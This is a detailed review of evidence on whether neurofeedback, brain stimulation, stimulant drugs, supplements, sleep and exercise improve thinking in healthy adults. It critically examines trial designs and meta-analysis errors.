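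Two randomised trials made the stricter comparison, using speed training as the alternative to memory training. Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, gave 57 people aged 30 to 60 five weeks of one or the other. They found no improvement in working memory, processing speed or fluid intelligence, and a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, favoured no benefit. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports a six-week trial in people aged 18 to 40 that added a third group with no training. Both training groups got better at the training tasks, but all three groups improved by similar amounts on the reasoning tests.

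## Does neurofeedback or brain stimulation improve thinking in healthy adults?

Memory drills are meant to change the brain through practice at a task. Neurofeedback and electrical stimulation act on brain activity more directly. In neurofeedback, people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to raise or lower it. In stimulation, electrodes on the scalp send a weak current through the skull. Neither needs surgery, so researchers can try both on healthy volunteers. Most of these trials test attention, memory or movement soon after the last session.

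### A neurofeedback session

Most neurofeedback uses electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small voltages at the scalp. These voltages fluctuate at several frequencies at once, and each form of training targets one or more of those frequencies.

| Rhythm | Cycles per second (hertz) | Why researchers train it |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 4–8 | Theta over the front of the head goes with better attention |
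| Alpha | 8–12 | It may help the brain to suppress irrelevant information |
| Sensorimotor rhythm | 12–15 | It appears just before some goal-directed actions |
| Low beta | 15–18 | Early experiments linked it to gains in attention |
| Gamma | 30–45 | Researchers have linked it to memory |

Trials that aim to improve attention most often target the sensorimotor rhythm, which is brain activity at 12–15 hertz. The trainer attaches an electrode to the crown of the head and reference electrodes to the ears. Software measures the rhythm's strength at baseline and sets a reward threshold, which might be 5.5 microvolts if the baseline average is 5. During training, it repeatedly measures the rhythm over the latest second or so. Whenever the strength rises above the threshold, a bar on the screen changes colour, a tone sounds or a character in a game moves forward. Many protocols also withhold the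 reward if theta or fast beta waves are too strong.

People can't feel their sensorimotor rhythm, so trainees have to experiment, perhaps by relaxing their shoulders or picturing a calm scene, and keep doing whatever moves the bar. *Efficacy of neurofeedback training for improving attentional performance in healthy adults* (Kimura, Noyama and colleagues, 2024) pooled trials that gave between 1 and 42 sessions. About half of the trials gave between 8 and 16.

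### Why some people never learn to change the signal

About 38 per cent of people fail to change the targeted brain activity, according to earlier work cited in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationships between real-time neurofeedback training parameters* (2025). Nobody knows exactly why, but possible reasons include differences in brain activity before training, fading motivation, and the mental effort of watching the feedback while trying to control it.

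The same meta-analysis pooled changes in brain activity from 55 groups of healthy adults. Between the first and last sessions, the targeted activity moved in the intended direction by 0.32 standard deviations on average. The change was 0.26 in the groups measured before and after the course. Changes were larger with games and other dynamic displays (0.50) than with plain bars or line graphs (0.16), and larger for the sensorimotor rhythm (0.66) than for alpha (0.18). Telling people which mental strategy to use made no significant difference.

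These figures measure change within the trained groups, without subtracting the change in a control group. The first-to-last comparison also showed signs of publication bias. For both reasons, the feedback itself probably changes the signal less than the averages suggest. This limits how much neurofeedback can improve thinking, because the person must first learn to change the signal, and the changed signal must then improve thinking. If raising a rhythm by one standard deviation improved attention by half a standard deviation, which would be a remarkably strong link, the average trainee's attention would improve by only about 0.16 standard deviations.

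### Effects on attention

Kimura and colleagues found 41 randomised trials of neurofeedback for attention in healthy adults. They could pool only 15, with 569 participants, mainly because the other papers did not report enough data to calculate an effect. The trained groups did better than the control groups by 0.27 standard deviations (margin of error 0.10 to 0.44). The size of the benefit depended on what the control group did.

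| Control group | Trials | Effect on attention | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7 | 0.36 | 0.003 to 0.73 |
| Another kind of training | 2 | 0.29 | −1.05 to 1.63 |
| Sham neurofeedback | 8 | 0.18 | −0.18 to 0.53 |

In sham neurofeedback, the trainee wears the same equipment and sees a similar display, but the display follows an unrelated signal, such as another person's recording. Only comparing real training with sham isolates the benefit of seeing one's own brain activity, and in these eight trials that benefit was not statistically significant.

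A placebo effect would produce the pattern in the table, where the estimated benefit is largest against people who did nothing and smallest against people who believed they were being trained. But the evidence for a placebo effect is also weak. The estimates did not differ significantly between the three kinds of control group, and the sham-controlled estimate is compatible with no benefit and with a true benefit of 0.27 or even 0.5. Kimura and colleagues calculated that eight of their ten subgroup analyses, including this one, had too little statistical power. They report that the individual studies had between 8 and 25 participants, whereas a single trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

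More data of the same kind would not entirely solve the problem. Kimura and colleagues checked 17 trials for bias, and only five clearly kept both participants and experimenters unaware of who was receiving real feedback. Three had conflicts of interest, such as an author who worked for a neurofeedback company. People who trained for longer did not benefit significantly more, but there were too few trials to rule out a modest advantage.

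### An effect of 6.64 standard deviations

Yeh, Ju and colleagues (2025) reported the most striking result in this field in *Comparative effectiveness of electroencephalogram-neurofeedback training of 3–45 frequency band on memory*. Alpha neurofeedback combined with working-memory training beat an active control by 6.64 standard deviations on working memory. The estimate comes from a network meta-analysis of 60 studies with 1,995 healthy participants. This method can compare two treatments that no trial has tested against each other. If one trial compares A with B and another compares B with C, adding the two results gives an estimate of the difference between A and C.

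That would be a gain of almost 100 points on an IQ scale. If scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one untrained person in 60 billion would do as well as the average trained person. No training programme has an effect close to this size, so the most likely explanation is an error in the data.

The only evidence on this combination comes from *Enhancing learning in a perceptual-cognitive training paradigm using EEG-neurofeedback* (Parsons and Faubert, 2021), a trial with ten people in each group. Volunteers practised following four moving balls among eight identical ones in a virtual cube, for ten sessions over five weeks. In the neurofeedback group, the target balls turned slightly red for up to half a second whenever the person's alpha rhythm slowed below 95 per cent of its baseline speed. In the sham group, the balls turned red at times taken from another participant's recording. At the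 end, everyone did the task without the red cues. The neurofeedback group beat the sham group by 1.27 standard deviations and an untrained group by 2.30.

Those are already very large effects, but they are far below 6.64. The discrepancy probably arises because Yeh and colleagues entered standard errors as though they were standard deviations. A standard error describes how precisely a study has measured the group's average, not how widely individual scores spread, and it is smaller than the standard deviation:

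standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of people)

With ten people in a group, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by about 3.16, so mistaking the standard error for the standard deviation makes a standardized effect look about 3.16 times too large. Yeh and colleagues list averages of 72, 55 and 43.5 for the neurofeedback, sham and untrained groups, with "standard deviations" of 3, 5 and 4.5. Dividing the resulting effects by 3.16 very nearly gives the effects that Parsons and Faubert reported, as it should if the listed figures are really standard errors.

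| Comparison | Effect from the numbers entered | The same effect ÷ 3.16 | Effect reported in the original trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurofeedback against sham | 4.12 | 1.30 | 1.27 |
| Neurofeedback against no training | 7.45 | 2.36 | 2.30 |
| Sham against no training | 2.42 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Three matches this close are unlikely to be a coincidence. The error then spread through the network to a comparison that nobody had made directly. Parsons and Faubert had no group that fits what Yeh and colleagues call an active control, where people receive real feedback on a brain rhythm that the experimenters are not trying to train. The figure of 6.64 comes from comparing their neurofeedback group with such groups indirectly, through other trials that used different people and memory tests.

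The usual checks could not detect this. Yeh and colleagues tested whether direct and indirect evidence agreed, but only one trial had studied the combination, so there was no independent evidence to compare it with. They also repeated the analysis without the smallest study, but that was a different trial. Another entry looks just as strange. For two trials in which lower scores were better, they converted the results with the formula (standard deviation ÷ average) × 100, which measures how spread out the scores are, not how good they are. In one of these trials, with seven people in each group, the converted scores differ by about seven standard deviations.

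Even the corrected effect is weak evidence about memory in general, because Parsons and Faubert tested people only on the task they had been practising. The experimenters also knew who was getting real feedback, and *A critical systematic review of the Neurotracker perceptual-cognitive training tool* reports that the Faubert Applied Research Centre promotes and sells the commercial version of the task. Well-timed hints seem to have helped more than the same hints at random times, so the method is interesting as a way to teach one skill faster. An independent group needs to repeat the study with many more participants.

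A narrower meta-analysis gives a more believable estimate for combining memory practice with neurofeedback. *The Effect of Cognitive Training with Neurofeedback on Cognitive Function* (Matsuzaki, Nouchi and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies with 166 people, all using infrared light to track blood flow at the front of the brain. Compared with sham feedback or other training, the combination improved working memory by 0.39 standard deviations and long-term memory by 0.38. It had no significant effect on attention or executive function. Three small studies are weak evidence, but the gains are at least plausible, since other kinds of training have produced gains of this size.

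Yeh and colleagues also found that alpha neurofeedback on its own improved memory for past events by 0.84 standard deviations compared with active controls. The confusion over standard errors does not seem to explain this result. In the figures they list, three trials found advantages of 1.4 to 1.7 standard deviations in remembering word pairs, while a fourth found none. Fu-Zen Shaw, one of Yeh's co-authors, also co-wrote all three successful trials. Memory for word pairs is still the most promising lead among the laboratory results, but a different group needs to test it in a large trial.

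### Is neurofeedback a placebo?

Researchers have tested neurofeedback most thoroughly as a treatment for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). If it can strengthen weak attention, it might also strengthen normal attention. *Neurofeedback and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity-Disorder (ADHD) in Children*, a favourable review, cites pooled results for standard protocols in which symptoms improved by 0.45 standard deviations according to parents and 0.36 according to teachers. It also describes four multicentre trials in which neurofeedback did better than partly active control treatments, either right after treatment or at follow-up.

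Parents usually know which treatment their child received, and they may see the improvement they hope for. Across 20 trials with 1,214 participants, most of them children, raters who probably did not know who had received neurofeedback reported an improvement of 0.04, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.18. This null result is much more informative than the one for healthy adults, because the margin excludes anything larger than a small average benefit. Nine trials that used standard protocols showed a small improvement of 0.21, but its lower limit was only 0.02.

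Robert Thibault and Amir Raz argue from results like these that neurofeedback is mainly a powerful placebo. It has many of the features that make placebos work, such as impressive equipment, a plausible story about the brain, an attentive practitioner and many hours of effort. Kimura and colleagues cite a study in which people reported better sleep after sham neurofeedback, even though it had not changed their brain activity.

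In ADHD, the results of neurofeedback trials were similar when analysts kept only the trials that had established that participants learned to control the signal. This is evidence against a reasonable objection from defenders of neurofeedback, that a sham-controlled trial is a fair test only if people in the real treatment group learn this control. If more than a third of them never do, they dilute the group's average.

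Another reply is that sham feedback may itself help. Zacarias, Bulathwatta and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-Based Neurofeedback in Athletes and Non-Athletes*, warn that a display driven by recorded or random brain signals could still produce non-specific changes in the brain. Someone who spends ten hours trying to control a display may get better at concentrating, even if the display doesn't reflect their own brain activity. Comparing real with sham feedback would then understate the benefit of the whole course, but it would still correctly show that the expensive part, the link to one's own brain activity, adds little. A researcher could get the remaining benefit from any absorbing exercise that demands concentration.

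The best results for neurofeedback in people without a disorder come from sport. *The Effect of EEG Neurofeedback Training on Sport Performance* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues) pooled 21 randomised trials and found an improvement of 0.78 standard deviations on sporting tasks. Studies that scored higher on a checklist for neurofeedback research had a larger average effect than the others (1.07 compared with 0.49), which is the opposite of what we would expect if careless methods had produced the effect.

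That is hard to explain by placebo alone, though the checklist scores full reporting as well as sound design. Zacarias and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, nearly all in sport, and found that none had publicly registered its plans in advance or shared its data. Only three used a sham display unconnected to any brain signal. The results of individual trials also conflict. One trial with 64 novice golfers found that training the sensorimotor rhythm or alpha improved putting. Another gave 38 footballers ten sessions and found no gain in attention or reaction time. In a third, with 31 athletes from several sports, the sham group's cognitive scores improved as much as the trained group's.

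A benefit for putting would also be easier to explain than a benefit for reasoning. The sensorimotor rhythm appears when someone is calm and still before a well-rehearsed movement, as a golfer needs to be for a few seconds before a putt. Working out why an experiment failed involves no equivalent moment to train.

### Electrical stimulation through the scalp

Unlike neurofeedback, electrical stimulation does not depend on the trainee learning anything. In direct-current stimulation, a device sends a constant current of one or two milliamps between two electrodes. The current is too weak to make brain cells fire, but it is thought to make cells under the positive electrode slightly more likely to fire and cells under the negative one slightly less likely, so the effect depends on where each electrode is placed.

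Random-noise stimulation uses a current of similar strength that constantly changes direction, typically at randomly varying frequencies between about 100 and 640 hertz, so it does not matter which electrode is which. People find it more comfortable than direct current, which makes it easier to hide who is getting the real treatment.

One proposed explanation for how noise could help the brain work is stochastic resonance, in which a little noise makes a weak signal easier to detect. Suppose a cell fires only when its input reaches 10 units, and a faint but meaningful signal peaks at 9. The cell never responds to the signal alone, but if noise adds or subtracts up to 2 units, it fires fairly often at the signal's peaks and hardly ever at its troughs, so its firing carries information about the signal. Too much noise would make it fire at random. Another proposal is that the changing current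 acts on sodium channels in the cell membrane and makes the cells more excitable.

*Effects of Transcranial Random Noise Stimulation On Cognitive Functions in Healthy Adults* (2026) pooled 13 randomised trials that compared this stimulation with a sham in 403 people. Most gave a single session of 10 to 22 minutes. Stimulation improved performance by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from −0.06 to 0.40, so the benefit was not statistically significant. The separate estimates for working memory (0.31), learning skills (0.11) and inhibiting a response (0.09) were not significant either. The overall result is fragile, because removing one unfavourable trial raised the average to 0.24 and made it significant.

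The most promising result came from running the current during the task, when performance was 0.37 standard deviations better than with the sham. Running it beforehand showed no benefit, but the difference between the two was not significant. A real difference would make sense if noise helps only signals that are present at the time, and it would suit someone who could wear a headset while studying. This was also one of 13 subgroup results in the meta-analysis. If stimulation did nothing and the results were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one would appear significant. The subgroups overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide.

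Experiments that combine stimulation with several days of learning are more relevant to research than single sessions. In a 2025 double-blind experiment by George Zacharopoulos, Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues, 72 people learned mathematics over five days and received either random electrical noise over the front of the brain, the same noise over the parietal lobe towards the back, or a sham. Stimulating the front helped people learn calculation if they started with a weak connection between their frontal and parietal regions, which is normally associated with learning calculation more slowly.

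This was a stronger test than most because it used a sham control and a subject that people actually study. But only some participants benefited, and with 72 people divided among three conditions, an effect that depends on a brain measurement could easily be a chance finding. If the effect is real, it would be more useful to people who struggle with arithmetic than to working scientists, most of whom are already good at learning mathematics. The experiment also tested calculation, which is very different from choosing a problem or constructing a proof.

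### Tests on scientific and professional work

None of the trials pooled in these meta-analyses measured scientific work. The meta-analyses included only studies that measured effects on attention, memory, brain activity or movement, so they would have excluded a trial that tracked researchers' output. Such a trial may exist, and its absence from the meta-analyses is not evidence that the methods fail to help researchers.

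A few studies come somewhat closer to skilled professional work. Kimura and colleagues cite a study of doctors who treat cancer with radiation, but it measured their mental workload during a simple test of responding or withholding a response, not the quality of their treatment plans. Parsons and Faubert cite an experiment by Egner and Gruzelier (2003) that reported better musical performance after neurofeedback.

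The case closest to pure intellectual work in the review by Zacarias and colleagues is a single chess player, a woman ranked among the top 100 in the world. After 14 sessions of neurofeedback combined with training to control other bodily signals, she solved 38 per cent more puzzles in a timed test and gained 20 to 25 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player who gains 25 points can expect to score about 54 per cent against a former equal, up from 50. The study had no control group, and a top player's rating can easily move that much without any treatment.

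## Do drugs, supplements, sleep or exercise make healthy people think better?

The evidence that stimulant drugs help people work better is weakest for those who are healthy and well rested. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, which causes severe daytime sleepiness, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine mainly for ADHD. Some students and professionals with neither condition take these drugs hoping to work better. The drugs certainly change brain activity, and taking a pill is much easier than spending weeks on memory drills or neurofeedback.

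### How the drugs act

Nerve cells signal to one another by releasing chemical messengers, which transporter proteins pull back into the cell. Methylphenidate blocks the transporter for dopamine and, more weakly, the one for noradrenaline, so both messengers stay active for longer (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, *Not so smart?*, 2023). Dextroamphetamine, a common form of amphetamine, does the same and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks the dopamine transporter too, but it also affects several other messengers, and researchers understand it less well.

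Dopamine and noradrenaline influence people's alertness and willingness to make an effort. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* describes research in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. This could help someone get through tedious work such as data cleaning without improving their reasoning.

One theory is that performance rises with dopamine up to a point and then falls. People with ADHD may start with low levels and have room to improve, while healthy people may already be near the best level. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva, Hook and Farah, 2015) cites four experiments in which stimulants appeared to impair people who normally performed especially well. If that pattern is real, the average benefit among volunteers may overstate the benefit for researchers.

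### Single doses in rested people

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. They analysed each drug separately and included only single-dose effects. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with the margin of error in brackets.

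| Type of task | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Holding back a response | 0.27 (−0.04 to 0.57) | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.21 (−0.15 to 0.57) |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.12) | 0.02 (−0.14 to 0.18) | One study only |
| Updating what is in memory | 0.28 (0.02 to 0.54) | 0.06 (−0.24 to 0.37) | 0.03 (−0.19 to 0.24) |
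| Spatial working memory | 0.21 (−0.03 to 0.44) | −0.14 (−0.50 to 0.21) | −0.01 (−0.50 to 0.48) |
| Recall | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.19) | 0.43 (0.20 to 0.65) | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.11) |
| Selective attention | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.36 to 0.42) | 0.98 (−1.15 to 3.11) |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 (−0.52 to 0.26) | 0.42 (0.19 to 0.65) | 1.08 (−0.40 to 2.55) |

The printed margin of error for methylphenidate's effect on sustained attention is a misprint that does not fit the result, so the margin given here is calculated from the published test statistic.

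Modafinil's overall effect of 0.12 would be less than two points on an IQ scale. It seems to help most with updating (replacing old items in memory with new ones), but this may be a chance result, because the differences between types of task were not statistically significant and the updating result changed when Roberts and colleagues left out individual studies. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), a meta-analysis of 19 trials, put the overall effect at 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) and also found no significant difference between types of task. Some of its trials were in psychiatric patients, who benefited about as much as other people.

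Methylphenidate did better, especially on recall and sustained attention. Dextroamphetamine had the same estimated overall effect, but results varied so much between studies that the true effect could be anything from slight harm to a gain of almost half a standard deviation. Roberts and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they conclude that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement and could probably be dropped from future research.

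The true averages may be lower for all three drugs, because Roberts and colleagues could not get usable data from 22 other papers, many of which had reported no effect. Even if the estimates are right, the earlier example of how test scores relate to research output implies a gain in output of only about 0.04 standard deviations for modafinil and 0.06 for methylphenidate. Those gains would require someone to take the drug continually without it ever becoming less effective.

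### Memory and exams

Ilieva and colleagues pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine with 1,409 participants. The benefit was 0.20 standard deviations for holding back a response, 0.13 for working memory, and 0.20 for remembering material within half an hour of learning it. It was larger, at 0.45, for remembering material an hour to a week later. This suggests that stimulants may help the brain store what it has just learned, which would be useful to anyone reading about a new field.

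The larger effect is less certain than it looks. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.26, and the six largest results all came from one laboratory, which tested only men and gave them amphetamine. That laboratory's methods may have been better at bringing out the effect, in which case the correction is too large. An independent group would need to repeat the experiments to find out.

Methylphenidate also improved memory in a small trial reported in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020). Each of 48 men took a drug in one session and a placebo in another. Sixteen took methylphenidate, 16 modafinil and 16 caffeine. A day after studying 72 words, the methylphenidate group remembered an average of 20.7 if they had taken the drug and 14.1 if they had taken the placebo. None of the drugs significantly improved performance on matrix problems,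 but 16 people are too few to detect a small gain.

Better recall of word lists does not necessarily lead to better exam results. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, gave 75 students 35 minutes to study four texts on subjects such as Viking settlements and naval warfare. The next day the students took an exam with questions about facts in the texts and inferences from them. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. The groups averaged 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 points out of 72, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

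The paper's title overstates the evidence. With about 25 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, almost twice the largest benefit in the meta-analyses. The students who took the drug before the exam scored about 0.36 standard deviations higher than the placebo group, which could easily be chance but could also be a real benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

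### Do easy tests hide a benefit?

Battleday and Brem (2015) reviewed 24 studies in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* and are more optimistic about the drug. They argue that many of the tests were too easy to show an improvement. As they explain in The Conversation's *Modafinil* (2015), psychologists designed many of these tests to detect impairment in patients, and healthy people do very well on them without any drug. Someone who already answers 19 of 20 questions correctly can gain only one point, however much a drug improves their thinking.

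On simple tests, about half of the studies of modafinil found improvements in attention, learning and memory. On more complex tests, the drug appeared to improve attention, learning and executive function consistently. A few studies found that people taking it did worse at divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, which could matter for research.

Easy tests probably hide some benefits. But Battleday and Brem judged whether each study found an improvement rather than pooling effect sizes, and the studies averaged only about 30 people. Roberts and colleagues used the hardest level when a study reported several, and still found an overall effect of just 0.12. Ilieva and colleagues found no sign that methylphenidate and amphetamine had smaller effects in studies where a ceiling effect was likely.

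A better test of the argument is to give people problems they often fail to solve. Two groups of experimenters have done this, one with optimisation puzzles and the other with chess.

### Hard optimisation problems

Bowman and colleagues used the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses from items, each with a weight and a value, to make the knapsack as valuable as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £66, and two others weigh 5 kilograms and are worth £50 each. An obvious method is to start with the item that has the most value per kilogram, which is the £66 one, but then nothing else fits. The best answer is to take the other two, for £100.

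With 10 or 12 items there are many more combinations, so people need a systematic way to search them. The problem is a reasonable model of some practical decisions, such as choosing which experiments to fit into a limited budget. It is less like research because people know all the rules, options and values from the start.

Forty adults aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. In each session they took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, in random order, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. They then tried eight knapsack problems twice each, on a screen that tracked the total weight and value. They found the best answer about half the time, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

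The drugs did not make people more likely to find the best answer; the estimated effect was slightly negative but not statistically significant. The total value of people's knapsacks was significantly lower on the drugs, though apparently by only about 0.3 per cent of the best possible value. The effects on effort were larger.

| Change compared with placebo | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine | Modafinil |
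|---|---|---|---|
| Time on each problem | +29.1 seconds | +18.8 seconds | +9.1 seconds (not significant) |
| Items moved in or out | +6.1 | +7.2 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Value gained per move | Lower | Lower | Lower |

After taking methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after taking a placebo. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs increase effort but reduce its quality.

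Their main measure of quality, the value gained per move, depends partly on how many moves people make. Suppose someone reaches 96 per cent of the best value in 12 moves, gaining an average of 8 percentage points per move. If they make six more moves looking for something better and end up back at 96 per cent, the average falls to 5.3, although the answer is no worse. *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults* (2017), the trial's public registration, listed accuracy as the main outcome and did not include value gained per move.

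Two other results from the trial are harder to explain by longer searching. The first full knapsack that people put together on the drugs had fewer items in common with the best answer, which suggests that they began less systematically. Modafinil also lowered the gain per move without a significant increase in the number of moves.

Bowman and colleagues also report that people who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa. They say this cannot be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones, because they randomised the order of the sessions. But someone who did well after the placebo partly through luck would tend to be closer to average on any other day, whatever the order. Luck alone would not normally carry the same people past the average, so the reversal may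 be real. Oddly, people who did relatively well on methylphenidate did relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, although the two drugs act in similar ways. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that stimulants harm the best thinkers.

### Tournament chess players

Chess players are already trained in a difficult intellectual skill, and their results are easy to score. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) tested 39 male players on four days each. The players took methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo and then played 20 games a day against a computer program set to match their strength. McClain (2017) reports in *Proven* that players had 15 minutes for all their moves in a game and the computer had six.

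All three drugs made people play more slowly. Learning and the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin* gives the average time as 9 minutes 13 seconds on the drugs, about a quarter longer than the 7 minutes 17 seconds on the placebo. As a result, players on the drugs more often ran out of time and lost. Across all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved results.

Franke and colleagues found a benefit only when they left out the 183 games players lost on time and adjusted for game length. In the remaining games, players scored significantly more on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release about the trial, compares the benefit to having the white pieces in every game, which raises the chance of winning by about five percentage points. The improvement with caffeine was smaller and not significant.

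McClain reports improvements of 15 per cent for modafinil, 13 per cent for methylphenidate and 9 per cent for caffeine. Wessendorf's *Doping im Schachsport* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 to 5.9 per cent, but these are probably the same results expressed differently. If players were scoring a little under 0.4 points a game, an extra 0.05 points would be about a 13 per cent improvement.

Leaving out games lost on time can make a drug appear to help when it doesn't, because the drugs affected which games were left out. In this invented example, the drug doesn't change how many games people win. It only makes them run out of time in six games that the computer would otherwise have won by checkmate.

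| Result | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 50 | 50 |
| Lost on the board | 48 | 42 |
| Lost on time | 2 | 8 |
| Share won, all games | 50% | 50% |
| Share won, leaving out losses on time | 51% | 54% |

The drug now seems to raise the share of wins by three percentage points. Adjusting for the length of the game creates a similar problem, because the drugs affected that too.

The adjusted result could still be right. Researchers seldom have to decide within seconds, so a drug that makes people think for longer might help them more than it helps someone playing fast chess. Klaus Lieb, one of the trial's leaders, accepts that the games were too short and says that other groups need to repeat the study. A trial with longer games could show whether the extra thinking leads to better moves, without the need to discard results.

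Franke and colleagues think the drugs make players more able or willing to spend time on a decision, but do not improve the quality of their thinking per minute. In the knapsack trial, people also worked for longer but did not find better answers. Both trials used difficult tasks on which people had room to improve, and neither supports the idea that a large benefit has been missed because tests were too easy.

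### Taking stimulants for months

These trials measured effects in the hours or days after a dose. Ilieva and colleagues found only one study of repeated doses and left it out because it was too different from the others. When people took a drug for more than one day, Roberts and colleagues used only the results from the first day. There is almost no evidence on whether stimulants help healthy people over the months that a research project takes.

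A drug may help less with repeated use because the body develops tolerance, so the same dose has less effect. A person who keeps taking it may also come to need it just to feel normal. But a small daily gain in concentration could add up if it lasted. Single-dose trials cannot show which of these outcomes to expect.

The most relevant long-term evidence comes from children with ADHD. Sambeth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate improved the children's symptoms much more than their academic achievement. If correcting a real attention problem improves schoolwork only modestly, the same drug is unlikely to greatly improve the work of adults who already concentrate well.

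Stimulants might still raise output by lengthening the working day. An extra hour on an eight-hour day would add 12.5 per cent more working time, which could be worth more than the small gains on tests. None of these trials measured this effect, and people might sleep less to get the extra hour. Wessendorf says common side effects include insomnia, a faster heartbeat and high blood pressure. Agitation and psychotic symptoms are very rare. He also describes a study that linked stimulant use to sudden unexplained death, though that kind of study cannot show that stimulants caused the deaths.

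Dependence is another risk, which Roberts and colleagues consider higher with methylphenidate than with modafinil. They also cite an earlier review that concluded that people taking these drugs may overestimate how well they are performing. That would be a particular problem in research, where it can take months to discover that an idea was wrong.

### Caffeine and supplements

In the trial by Repantis and colleagues, caffeine shortened reaction times on a test of sustained attention but did not significantly improve memory, reasoning or creativity. It is harder to tell whether caffeine raises regular coffee drinkers above their normal performance. If a trial makes them give up coffee beforehand, the placebo group may be in withdrawal, and the caffeine group may only be returning to normal. Repantis and colleagues partly avoided this problem by excluding regular caffeine users. Caffeine withdrawal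 could also affect trials of other stimulants, but Ilieva and colleagues found no sign that methylphenidate and amphetamine worked better in studies that had restricted caffeine.

Creatine, which the body uses to store energy in muscle and brain cells, is the supplement with the most promising recent results. *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 16 trials with 492 people. Creatine improved memory by 0.31 standard deviations but had no significant effect on executive function or overall cognition. Some trials were in patients, who benefited more than healthy people, so the average may overstate the gain for a healthy researcher.

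There is even less evidence on the racetams, drugs that people often buy online as memory aids. Roberts and colleagues meant to include them but found only one study of healthy adults that met their criteria.

### Sleep, and the difference between repair and enhancement

A treatment can improve thinking by bringing a tired or ill person back to their usual level, or by raising a healthy, rested person above theirs. A trial in tired people measures mostly the first effect, so a large benefit there does not mean that the treatment would help someone who had slept well.

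*Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* cites a review in which modafinil improved memory and executive function significantly more in people who had lost sleep than in rested people. But when people went without sleep for a long time, repeated doses did not stop their performance from getting worse.

The harm from lost sleep is much better established than any benefit from stimulants in rested people. *The neurocognitive consequences of sleep restriction* (Lowe, Safati and Hall, 2017) pooled 61 studies of people who had slept less than usual but had not stayed up all night. Sleep restriction lowered performance on cognitive tests by an average of 0.38 standard deviations, about three times modafinil's overall benefit in the analysis by Roberts and colleagues. Sustained attention declined more than long-term memory.

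The effects of short nights also build up. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, randomly assigned healthy adults to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, or to stay awake for three days. The four-hour and six-hour groups got steadily worse at tests of attention and working memory. By the end, they were about as impaired as people who had gone one or two full nights without sleep. But their ratings of how sleepy they felt rose only slightly after the first few days, so people who believe they have adapted to short nights may be mistaken.

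The experiment had only 48 participants and used simple laboratory tests, so we can't tell from it how much sleep loss reduces a scientist's output of good papers. People also differ in how much sleep they need. But for researchers who regularly sleep much less than they need, sleeping more is probably a better way to improve than any of the drugs in these trials, and it is much safer. It would do little for the many researchers who already sleep enough.

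### Exercise and meditation

Recent reviews of exercise have reached very different conclusions. *Effectiveness of exercise for improving cognition, memory and executive function* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) combined 133 systematic reviews covering 2,724 randomised trials, and reported improvements of 0.42 standard deviations in general cognition, 0.26 in memory and 0.24 in executive function. The review included children, older people and people with various illnesses, so some of the benefit may come from restoring impaired cognition.

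Ciria, Román-Caballero and colleagues (2023) looked only at healthy people in *An umbrella review of randomized control trials on the effects of physical exercise on cognition*. They pooled the individual trials from 24 earlier meta-analyses and found an average benefit of 0.22. The estimate fell to 0.13 when they adjusted for initial differences between the groups and for whether the control group had been active, and to 0.05 (with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.14) when they corrected for publication bias.

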